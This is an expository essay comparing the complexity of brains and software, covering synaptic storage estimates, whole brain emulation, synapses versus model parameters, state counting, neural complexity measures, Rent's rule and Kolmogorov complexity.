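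Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reach a higher limit using a similar method. They reviewed tasks from typing to competitive video games and found that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. Memory champions aren't much faster. One who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5 bits per second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds about 18. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping or forgetting anything would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

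One objection is that people may absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even if their brains had learned this perfectly, they would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument works well for the general statistics of a scene, which take few bits to record because they are much the same everywhere in the field of view. It applies less to the details of particular things, such as how a familiar voice sounds on a bad telephone line.

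These rates also depend on what people already know. Zheng and Meister count English text at about 1 bit per letter, because a reader who knows English can predict most of it. A beginner can predict much less, so the same page contains more information for them. Correcting for this would raise the totals, especially for childhood, but a ten-thousandfold increase seems unlikely.

### Capacity and retained knowledge

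The estimates from synapses and from memory tests are very far apart:

10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

10⁹ bits = 125 megabytes

A terabyte is a million megabytes, so the first figure is about 470,000 times the second. Using 2 bits per synapse reduces the first figure to 25 terabytes, and using 10¹⁵ synapses raises it to nearly 600 terabytes. With Zheng and Meister's 4 gigabytes in place of Landauer's estimate, the original ratio is still about 15,000.

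The two estimates can both be right because they measure different things. Fifty-nine terabytes is the space needed to record the strength of every synapse, if the strengths could vary independently. This is a capacity in Turing's sense, and a newborn's synapses would have one too. Landauer's 125 megabytes is an estimate of how much people have learned and can still use.

Much of the capacity can't hold memories of experience. Some synapses help to control breathing or detect edges in an image, and must have roughly the same strengths in everyone. Zheng and Meister round the synapse figure to 50 terabytes and call it a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain.

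Memories also have to be retrievable. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* contrasts an ideal observer, who could inspect each synapse directly, with a real network, which can recover what it has stored only through the firing of its neurons. The difference can be large. In a simple memory network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, N neurons with about N² connections can reliably store about 0.14 × N random patterns of N bits each. That is about 0.14 bits per connection, although an observer could read several bits from each connection's strength. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold less than 2 terabytes.

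Brains differ from Hopfield networks, and theorists are still working out how to measure the information that connections store. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) calculates the mutual information between a set of memories and the connections of a model network, which is the number of bits you learn about the memories by knowing the connections. It considers connections singly, in pairs and in larger groups, since a group may contain information that no single connection does.

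Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store them. If so, a machine with just enough memory to hold a person's knowledge, 125 megabytes, might not be able to use that knowledge as a person does.

### Storage for a copy of the brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure into software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This needs a figure of the first kind, because the copy has to record every synapse, whether or not it holds a memory. How much else it has to record is an open question, so Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), calculated the storage needed at several levels of detail. The table gives five of them.

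| Level of detail | What the copy records | Storage in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections, at 8 bytes each | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁶ electrical and related values, at 1 byte each | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁸ amounts of small molecules, at 1 byte each | 1 million |
| Proteome | 10¹⁹ amounts of proteins and small molecules, at 1 byte each | 10 million |
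| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules, at 31 bytes each | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The smallest of these estimates is about 136 times the 59 terabytes worked out above. It assumes ten times as many synapses and 64 bits for each instead of 4.7, since a copy of the brain also has to record which neurons each synapse connects and what state it is in. The largest estimate for the same brain is about 40 billion times the smallest.

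Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the level of detail an emulation needs as unresolved. They list proteins, hormone-like signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells as things it might have to include. They also report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of moving data between processors, rather than processing power.

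Scanning a brain takes far more storage than the finished copy does. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the data to reach exabytes (millions of terabytes) even for small mammals. The images behind Shapson-Coe and colleagues' map of human cortex took up 1.4 million gigabytes for 150 million synapses, or about nine million bytes per synapse, compared with eight bytes in the first row of the table. Almost all the image data shows where the membranes are, and a copy doesn't need it once somebody has traced the connections.

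Imitating what a person says takes much less information than emulating that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

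### Synapses and parameters

Many comparisons between brains and neural networks treat one synapse as equal to one parameter. In *Hostages*, a mathematician's essay on AI, Mordecki (2026) compares the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with the 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters of the largest networks, but cautions that the two are very different objects. The leading companies mostly keep the sizes of their models secret. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a published size of about a trillion (10¹²) parameters. By these figures, the brain has at least 100 times as many synapses as the largest networks have parameters.

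Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can store. They trained small language models, with no more than about 20 million parameters, on random strings. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They increased the number of strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

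Morris and colleagues measured how much information a network could give back, 3.6 bits per parameter, whereas Bartol and colleagues measured how much an observer could read from the size of a spine, 4.7 bits per synapse. The similar figures therefore do not show that parameters and synapses are nearly equivalent. The 4.7 bits correspond instead to the 16 bits in which a parameter is stored.

Whether the brain or a large network holds more depends on whether we compare storage capacity or remembered information. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, so the brain's capacity of 59 terabytes is about 30 times larger. At 3.6 bits each, the same network could memorise about 450 gigabytes, which is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. This second comparison is still uneven, because Morris and colleagues filled their models to capacity and no one has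 done the same with a person. The extrapolation to a trillion parameters is also untested. It would still be unsurprising if large networks retained more than people do, since Mordecki estimates that they train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

A synapse also isn't equivalent to a parameter. Zheng and Meister note that the retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, with the same circuits repeated across the field of view. Image-recognition networks often also reuse one small set of parameters at every point in a picture. The retina needs a separate synapse at each point, so thousands of synapses may correspond to a single parameter. But a synapse can do things that a parameter can't, such as becoming temporarily weaker after a burst of signals. Counting one synapse as one parameter ignores both the repetition,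 which inflates the brain's count, and the synapse's extra abilities, which the count leaves out.

### Imitating a single neuron

Another approach is to measure how large an artificial network has to be to do the job of one neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started with a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed the model random input signals, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to do this accurately.

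Most of that depth came from NMDA receptors, which sit on the dendrites and make nearby inputs reinforce one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The study measured how hard it was for one particular kind of network to imitate the neuron, though people have cited the result as evidence that a neuron is as complex as a deep network and that comparisons based on synapses greatly underrate the brain. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) introduced a different model, with internal memories that fade at different speeds, much as signals do in real dendrites. This model matched the same model neuron with about 8,000 parameters, whereas the earlier networks had used millions.

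Such a figure is therefore only an upper limit, and a better design may lower it again. Multiplying either figure by the number of neurons would also overstate the total, because some of the parameters describe how that type of cell works, and a program could store them once for all cells of the type. It would need to store separately only what differs between cells, such as the strengths of their synapses. Both studies also imitated a simulated neuron, which leaves out anything a living one does that the simulation's designers didn't know about or include.

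Estimates of the brain's speed, which many AI forecasts have relied on, also depend on how much work each neuron does. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* quotes an older range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. The most thorough study is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Combining several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. Both figures assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

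## Counting possible states and measuring how parts depend on one another

People often convey the brain's complexity by saying that it has more possible states, or more possible circuits, than the universe has atoms. In an interview for Web of Stories, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman said that the cortex has about 30 billion neurons and a million billion connections, and that the number of different ways they could connect was "ten followed by a million zeros". He put the number of particles in the known universe at ten followed by 83 zeros. McGuire (2008), in *neuronal connections*, quotes another version, in which Edelman called such numbers "hyper-astronomical" and gave a figure with 79 zeros for the particles.

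### More states than atoms

Edelman's claim is true of the brain, but it is also true of very small amounts of computer memory. A megabyte, counted as 2²⁰ bytes, has 8,388,608 bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so the number of states is

2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ ≈ 10²⁵²⁵²²²,

or roughly 1 followed by two and a half million zeros. Edelman's figure for the brain has only a million zeros, and about 415 kilobytes of memory would match it. Beating the number of particles takes 35 bytes, enough to store a sentence of 35 letters and spaces.

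His figure is far too low for the numbers he started from, though in McGuire's version he did say "at least". If each of a million billion connections could only be present or absent, they would have 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, which is 1 followed by about 300 trillion zeros. 125 terabytes of disk space has exactly as many possible states, and a handful of large hard drives would provide it.

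State counts get so large because each new part multiplies them. One more bit doubles the number of states, and a second megabyte squares it. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so two megabytes count as twice as much as one. Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states. A state count therefore gives the same information as a figure in bits or terabytes, but it makes any system look immense.

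The comparison with particles also compares the number of ways the brain's connections can be arranged with the number of particles in the universe, not with the number of ways those particles can be arranged. A million billion connections is a negligible number beside 10⁸³ particles, and the universe also has more possible arrangements, because particles can be arranged in different ways too.

Edelman used the number differently, to explain why he thought the brain was unlike a computer. Each brain wires itself differently as it grows, and he argued that if these differences were errors in a program, the number of possible corrections would be unbelievably large. The huge number of possible circuits is a good reason to doubt that genes specify every connection, but we can't infer from it how many of the differences between circuits affect what the brain does.

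### Possible, reachable and distinct states

A count of possible states includes every combination of settings, whether or not the system could get into it. The reachable states are those the system can get into from its starting state. Two states are behaviourally distinct if some sequence of inputs would make the system respond differently depending on which state it was in.

Suppose a program reads a million binary digits, stores them all, and reports after each one whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. By the end, the memory that holds the digits could be in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, depending on the input. But at each step, the only fact about the earlier digits that affects later answers is whether they contain an even or an odd number of 1s. A program that stored only that fact, in a single bit, could give all the same answers.

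A program can also have far fewer reachable states than possible ones. Memory that it never writes to adds possible states but no reachable ones. If a program always starts in the same state and follows fixed rules, then after reading 100 bits of input it can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, however much memory it has.

These lines are harder to draw for a brain, because its wiring depends on chance events during growth as well as on what the senses take in. Many combinations can also be ruled out because they would not make a working brain, as Zheng and Meister objected. It is easier to limit the number of states that any one brain passes through. A brain that entered a new state every millisecond for 80 years would go through about 2.5 × 10¹² states, a number with 13 digits.

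Many differences between brains also seem to have little effect on behaviour. In *Making up the Mind*, a review of one of Edelman's books, Sacks (1993) explains that genes cannot specify the exact destination of each developing nerve cell, so even identical twins have differently wired brains at birth. Edelman and Giulio Tononi later used the word degeneracy for the ability of different structures to produce the same result. They pointed out that many different brain circuits can produce the same movement, and some injuries appear to have little effect, at least in familiar surroundings.

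Two circuits that produce the same movement in familiar surroundings might respond differently to an injury or an unusual problem, and Edelman and Tononi thought that degeneracy helped brains adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Two states are equivalent only if no future input would make them behave differently, and an experimenter can test only a few of the possible inputs. The number of behaviourally distinct states is the most important count for somebody who wants to build a machine with human abilities, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

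### Who decides what counts as a state

All three counts depend on somebody first choosing what to include in a description of the system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, thought this choice was unavoidable. In a 1956 book he used the example of a pendulum, which has a length and a position but also a temperature, a chemical make-up, a film of moisture and some bacteria. Nobody studies all of these at once. Ashby therefore used "system" to mean a list of variables that somebody had picked for a purpose, not the object itself.

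In a 1973 paper he applied the same idea to complexity, which he measured by the amount of information needed to describe a system. A neurophysiologist, who sees fibres and enzymes, would need a very long description of a sheep's brain. A butcher only has to distinguish it from about thirty other kinds of meat, which takes

log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits.

Ashby added that a bicycle, which most people would call simple, could have a great deal of significant detail if it were the only clue to a crime. *Ashby on object system and complexity* (2016) reproduces both passages from a paper by the systems scientist George Klir. It also gives Ashby's conclusion that complexity is "something in the eye of the beholder". Ashby thought no other way of measuring it was workable.

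People still can't choose whatever answer they like, because once the butcher has listed the thirty meats, anyone who uses that list will get about five bits. Software and brains are hard to compare this way because they come with different lists. In *Measuring amount of computation done by C.elegans using whole brain neural activity*, Li, Leifer and Wolpert (2025) point out that engineers decide in advance which physical features of a computer stand for which logical values. Nobody has supplied such a mapping for a brain, so researchers have to infer one from what they observe, and many different mappings may fit.

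### Whether a rock can run a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the problem was much worse, because every ordinary object fits every program. He was attacking the view that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. If he was right, "the program the brain runs" would also have no definite complexity, since a program of any length would fit the brain equally well.

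Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, each of which is a list of states with a rule that fixes which state follows each one. One such automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and an observer can match it to a rock watched from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting the rock, so Putnam assumed that its exact physical condition is never the same twice. The observer can call the conditions it goes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If A means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. An observer can label the rock in the same way to match any other automaton of this kind.

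John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him, which he said could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir explains that if having a mind only required a certain pattern of computation, the rock would have a mind, and every human brain would have infinitely many, one for each pattern that somebody could read into it. The view that every physical system performs every computation is called unlimited pancomputationalism. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes about computation in philosophy regards this view as a serious problem, because it would make the claim that something computes trivial.

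In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle disputed the claim that the brain is itself a digital computer. He still thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam had matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. A program also determines what would happen in situations that do not arise. A pocket calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would have shown 13 if someone had entered 6 and 7 instead. Labels that somebody attaches to a rock afterwards do not determine what would have happened in other situations.

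Chalmers found two such faults in the construction. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it would have gone through other physical conditions, which might not have followed the pattern. The automaton may also have further states, C and D, with a rule that D follows C. If C never comes up between 12:00 and 12:07, Putnam's labels don't match C to any condition of the rock, so they can't ensure that the rock would go from C to D. Chalmers therefore required every rule of the automaton to hold in the object, including rules that a particular run never uses.

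He then showed that this requirement was still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states can stand for the states of the actual run. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that begins from one of the unused states, and further dial positions can cover any states that remain. The object then satisfies all the automaton's rules. Marks on a rock can act as a dial and radioactive decay might act as a clock, so a great many ordinary objects would still count as running any automaton that has no input.

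Chalmers's solution was to consider automata whose states, like those of a real computer, consist of the values of many separate parts. He required each part to correspond to its own part of the physical object, and the rules to hold for every combination of values and inputs. A megabyte of memory has 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ possible combinations of values, and a rock would have to respond correctly in every one of them. This number adds nothing to the figure of one megabyte as a measure of complexity, but it shows how unlikely an arbitrary object is to meet Chalmers's conditions by accident.

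Mark Bishop rejected this reply in a 2002 paper, *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Rather than defend Putnam's full conclusion, he relied only on the claim that an object could match a program's run on one fixed input over a limited time. Rules that the run never uses do not affect what physically happens during it, so he argued that they could not determine whether a machine was conscious.

Bishop's objection is serious when asking which systems are conscious, but much weaker when asking how hard a system would be to build. A program that works only on an input fixed in advance is just a recording, and people who want a machine to do intellectual work need it to handle new inputs. For their purposes, Chalmers is right that the unused rules belong to the program. Observers can still choose the level of detail, as Ashby said, but once they have chosen, the object's causes and effects determine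 which descriptions are correct.

### How much the parts depend on one another

Storage capacity takes no account of how the parts of a system affect one another. In 1994, Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure that does consider this, which they called neural complexity. It is based on mutual information, which for two groups of parts, X and Y, is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X and Y together),

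where H is Shannon's entropy, the same quantity that Samavat and colleagues calculated for synapse sizes.

To find the neural complexity of a system with n parts, take a single part and work out the mutual information between it and all the others. Do this for every part and average the results. Then do the same for every pair of parts, every group of three, and so on up to groups of half the system, and add up the averages:

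C = Σ average I(group of k parts; the rest), for k from 1 to n/2.

If four bits are independent, like four tossed coins, knowing some of them gives no information about the others, and the complexity is 0. If one bit is random and the other three are copies of it, any group shares exactly 1 bit of information with the rest. The average is then 1 for single bits and 1 for pairs, and the complexity is their sum, 2.

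Now suppose the second bit is a copy of the first and the fourth is a copy of the third, with no connection between the two pairs. Each single bit still shares 1 bit with the rest, through its copy. Of the six ways to choose two bits, two select a bit and its copy, which share nothing with the remaining bits. The other four select one bit from each pair, and these share 2 bits with the rest. The average for two bits is (2 × 0 + 4 × 2) / 6 ≈ 1.33, and adding the average of 1 for single bits gives a total of about 2.33.

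| Four bits | Total entropy | Average for single bits | Average for pairs | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three random, and a fourth that makes the number of 1s even | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two copied pairs | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| All copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As its inventors intended, the measure scores complete independence and complete uniformity lower than a mixture of the two. But some of its results are odd. Four copies of one bit tie with a set in which the fourth bit depends on all the other three, although the second arrangement is surely more intricate. Two pairs that are independent of each other have the highest score in the table. The gap between independent pairs and copies grows with the number of bits. Twenty copies of one bit have a neural complexity of 10, while ten independent pairs score about 37.6.

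The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) put the limit at about 20 parts, because the method has to consider every way of dividing the system in two. Twenty parts have 524,287 such divisions. The 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* have about 4 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than Edelman's figure for the number of particles in the universe.

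Heesom-Green and colleagues used a simpler measure. They gave each network one score for how far it separates into modules and another for how easily signals can travel between any two parts, then divided the smaller score by the larger. A result near 1 means the two scores are nearly equal. They called this neural complexity, the same name as the 1994 measure, but the values of the two measures are not comparable.

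Researchers measured the structural complexity of small artificial networks that controlled simulated animals. The animals had to find food on a grid, and the colours that marked edible food changed with the seasons. Over 400 generations of artificial evolution, the networks' structural complexity rose mainly as a by-product of their size. Most software metrics also rise with the number of lines of code.

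The 1994 measure raises a further problem when applied to a program. It depends on how often each combination of values occurs, and a program has no such frequencies until somebody chooses its input. A browser displaying a blank page leaves most of its memory unchanged, so nearly all of its bits would have an entropy of zero and share no information with the others. The same browser playing a video would score much higher. The simpler measure avoids this problem because it uses only the pattern of connections, but it ignores what passes along them.

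Tononi later developed integrated information theory, which aims to measure consciousness. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of a system's causal structure is lost when the system is divided at its weakest point. According to the theory, an ordinary computer has hardly any Φ even while running a perfect simulation of a brain, because Φ depends on how the circuits physically affect one another and not on the program. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough flat grid of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted this result and replied that the grid would be conscious, and that our intuitions about which things are conscious are a poor reason to reject a theory. Either way, Φ can't measure the complexity of software, because the same program would give different values on different hardware.

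### Wiring in brains and computer chips

A few studies have measured living and artificial systems on a single scale, but none of them compares software with a human brain. The closest is by Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), who compared brains with computer hardware in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*. They used Rent's rule, which an IBM employee called E. F. Rent discovered in the 1960s. If you cut a piece containing N components out of a circuit, the number of connections you have to sever is roughly

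C = k × Nᵖ,

where k is the average number of connections per component. The Rent exponent, p, shows how quickly a piece's outside connections increase with its size. With an exponent of 0.75, a piece with 16 times as many components has 8 times as many connections to the rest of the circuit. As Freiberger (2010), in *Wiring up brains*, explains, nobody set out to design circuits that follow this rule. Engineers were trying to make chips better and cheaper, and the pattern emerged.

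Bassett and colleagues divided each network into halves, quarters and smaller pieces, cutting as few connections as possible each time, and calculated the exponent from the results. They also rewired each network in two ways, once at random and once to make the connections as short as possible.

| Network | Parts | Rent exponent | After random rewiring | After rewiring for short connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
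| Circuit from a computer chip | 440 components | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Human brain, from 259 people's scans | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Human brain, from five people's scans | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The differences between the four exponents are within the margin of error. Each network could have had shorter wiring, but only with a less complex pattern of connections. Bassett and colleagues suggested that evolution and the chip industry had both favored better performance over shorter wiring. In computer circuits, higher exponents do go with greater capability, and high-performance processors have higher exponents than memory chips. All the networks also consisted of modules that contained smaller modules.

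The human results are the least secure. A region in these networks contains millions of neurons, and the links in the network from 259 people were indirect, because the researchers connected two regions if their volumes tended to vary together from person to person. A later review, *The fractal brain*, still treats it as an open question whether Rent's rule holds in the mammalian cortex. The worm's exponent is better supported because it comes from a map of individual neurons, but it barely differs from the exponent of the same network after random rewiring.

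Even if the exponents are exactly right, they don't measure size. A circuit of 440 components and a brain of 86 billion neurons can have the same exponent, much as a small triangle can have the same angles as a large one. The exponent also reveals little about what a network does. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the report on an earlier map of part of the fruit fly's brain, notes that Rent's rule applies almost independently of a system's function. A chip also has the same wiring whether it runs a chess program or nothing, so this comparison can't measure the complexity of software.

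### The Linux kernel and a bacterium

Yan and colleagues measured software in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010), but they compared it with a bacterium rather than a brain. They compared the call graph of the Linux kernel, a diagram of which functions in the program call which others, with the network of genes in *Escherichia coli* that switch other genes on and off.

The researchers sorted the genes of *E. coli* and the functions of the Linux kernel into three levels by the same rules. According to National Geographic's *Linux Versus E. coli*, a gene that controls others but is not controlled by any is a master regulator, one that both controls and is controlled is a middle manager, and one that is controlled but controls none is a workhorse.

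Both networks are hierarchies, but with opposite shapes. *E. coli* has a few master regulators at the top and many regulated genes at the bottom. Linux has many functions at the top, which call a small set of general-purpose functions at the bottom. As a result, modules overlap heavily in Linux but are fairly independent in the bacterium.

Yan and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two systems change. In *E. coli*, the most connected genes evolve slowly, since a random mutation in one of them can disrupt many others. In Linux, the most connected functions change quickly, because programmers keep adjusting them and can repair whatever else the change affects. Programmers reuse code to save effort, as Brooks observed, so many parts of the program come to depend on the same few functions. The bacterium's network is less efficient but more robust to accidental damage.

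Other comparisons of Linux with gene networks have found more similarity. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* examines which Debian packages require which others, and reports that these networks resemble gene networks in having few connections for their size, clear modules and short paths between parts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes a study of how often particular components survive in bacterial genomes and in Linux systems. These results need not conflict with those of Yan and colleagues. A package contains many functions, so a network of packages can have a different shape from the network of functions inside one program. Ashby's point applies here too, because the answer depends on what the researchers count as a part.

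### Computation in a worm

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much computation a system does simply by observing it, without knowing what it is computing. They recorded a system's activity and had a statistical model reproduce the recording from a much smaller set of numbers. If the reproduction was poor, or needed more numbers, they inferred that the system was doing more computation.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on systems whose order of complexity was already widely agreed. These included the 256 simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to the states of their neighbours. Researchers sort these automata into four classes, from ones that quickly settle into uniformity to ones that can in principle carry out any computation. Only one of the four kinds of statistical model they tried, a neural network that tracked how the activity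 changed over time, put all four classes in the right order.

They then applied that model to *C. elegans*, a worm that other researchers have tried to emulate in software. They recorded most of the neurons in the worm's head using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The activity was harder to reproduce in freely moving worms than in worms paralysed by a drug. When the researchers divided the recordings into 15-second sections, scores were highest for reversing and turning, lower for crawling forwards, and lowest for immobility. Movement can blur the images and make activity look more complicated than it is, so they repeated the measurement with a protein that glows steadily whatever the neurons do. The scores were much lower, which suggests that most of the difference came from the neurons.

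This measures computation only if activity that is harder to reproduce involves more computing. Random noise is also hard to reproduce, and Li and colleagues found that adding noise raised the scores, although moderate amounts didn't change their order. They also stress that their results are relative. The scores can rank a worm's reversing above its crawling, but they don't show how much computation either involves.

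Tests on cellular automata suggest that the method would not give a fair comparison between a running program and a brain, even though it needs only a recording of activity from each. Some automata that merely repeat a simple pattern got extremely high scores, because the model assumes that activity changes smoothly and these automata switch abruptly from one step to the next. The bits in a computer's memory also switch abruptly, so even a very simple program could appear to be doing a great deal of computation.

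## The shortest description of a program or a brain

A line count measures the program that somebody happened to write, which may be far longer than it needs to be. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by considering only the shortest program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed reference machine, which can be a particular computer or a programming language. In symbols, the complexity of a string x on a machine U is

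K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest p for which U(p) = x.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of measuring complexity by the length of the shortest description in the 1960s. It applies to anything people can store in a file, including a program, a genome or a connectome.

### Repetitive and random strings

The string 010101… with 10,000 digits takes 10,000 bits to write out, but one line of Python prints it:

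```python
print("01" * 5000)
```

The line has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. Changing 5000 to 500000 makes it print a million digits, 100 times as many, but lengthens the description by only two characters.

If you toss a coin 10,000 times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the shortest program that prints the result will almost certainly have to contain the whole list, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 9,990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

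A string can also look random without being complex. The binary digits of π have no obvious pattern, but a short program can calculate any number of them (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. Octave, a language for mathematics, solves a system of linear equations in one line, while plain BASIC needs a much longer program. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two suitable reference machines there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

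|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. A Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x, produces x. The LISP complexity of x can therefore exceed its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, and the length of each compiler does not depend on x.

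The word "suitable" excludes some machines. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes one that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. This machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but it doubles the complexity of every string, so no constant bounds the difference between the two machines' measurements.

The theorem is most useful for strings of growing length, because the fixed constant c eventually becomes negligible beside them. It is much less useful for comparing two objects. Suppose A has a shorter description than B on one machine. Changing machines could lengthen A's description by c and shorten B's by c, so A's is certain to stay shorter only if the original gap was more than 2c. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a statement giving one object a definite complexity "is not very meaningful". The problem is worst for short strings,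 whose complexity values *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) describes as extremely sensitive to the choice of machine.

### Why nobody can calculate it

We could look for the shortest program that prints x by running every program in order of length until one prints it. But some programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. If a short program is still running after a year, we can't always tell whether it will eventually print x.

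No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. If the whole program was a million bits long, it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest such program, and a longer search may lower that bound. Vitányi shows that this search eventually reaches the true value, but that nobody can tell in general when it has. No similar method produces lower bounds that converge on the true value. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that any sound set of mathematical axioms can establish the randomness of only finitely many strings, although almost all strings are random.

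The combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on the original's complexity, because together they reproduce the original. This bound may be far above the true value. Ordinary compressors rely on repeated sequences and uneven frequencies, so they can remove almost nothing from the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

Vitányi assumes that natural data rarely contains anything like π, whose digits look random but can be generated by a short program. If so, a good compressor should come close to the length of the shortest description. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), this depends on the source of the data, since a system with a lot of computing power can produce many patterns that only look random. That is a particular problem for software and perhaps for brains.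 Turing's number-answering program at Manchester was tiny, but a compressor would probably have failed to shorten a long record of its answers.

### Is a person simpler than Microsoft Word?

In January 2025 a writer using the name Malmesbury published an essay arguing that a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word. It treated the size of a working program as an upper bound on complexity, so that Tetris, which fits in a file of 6.5 kilobytes, has a complexity of at most 6.5 kilobytes. For a human, the corresponding file is the genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record:

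3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

A current copy of Word can take up more than a gigabyte. Malmesbury's larger point was that people can't build a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, not too complex.

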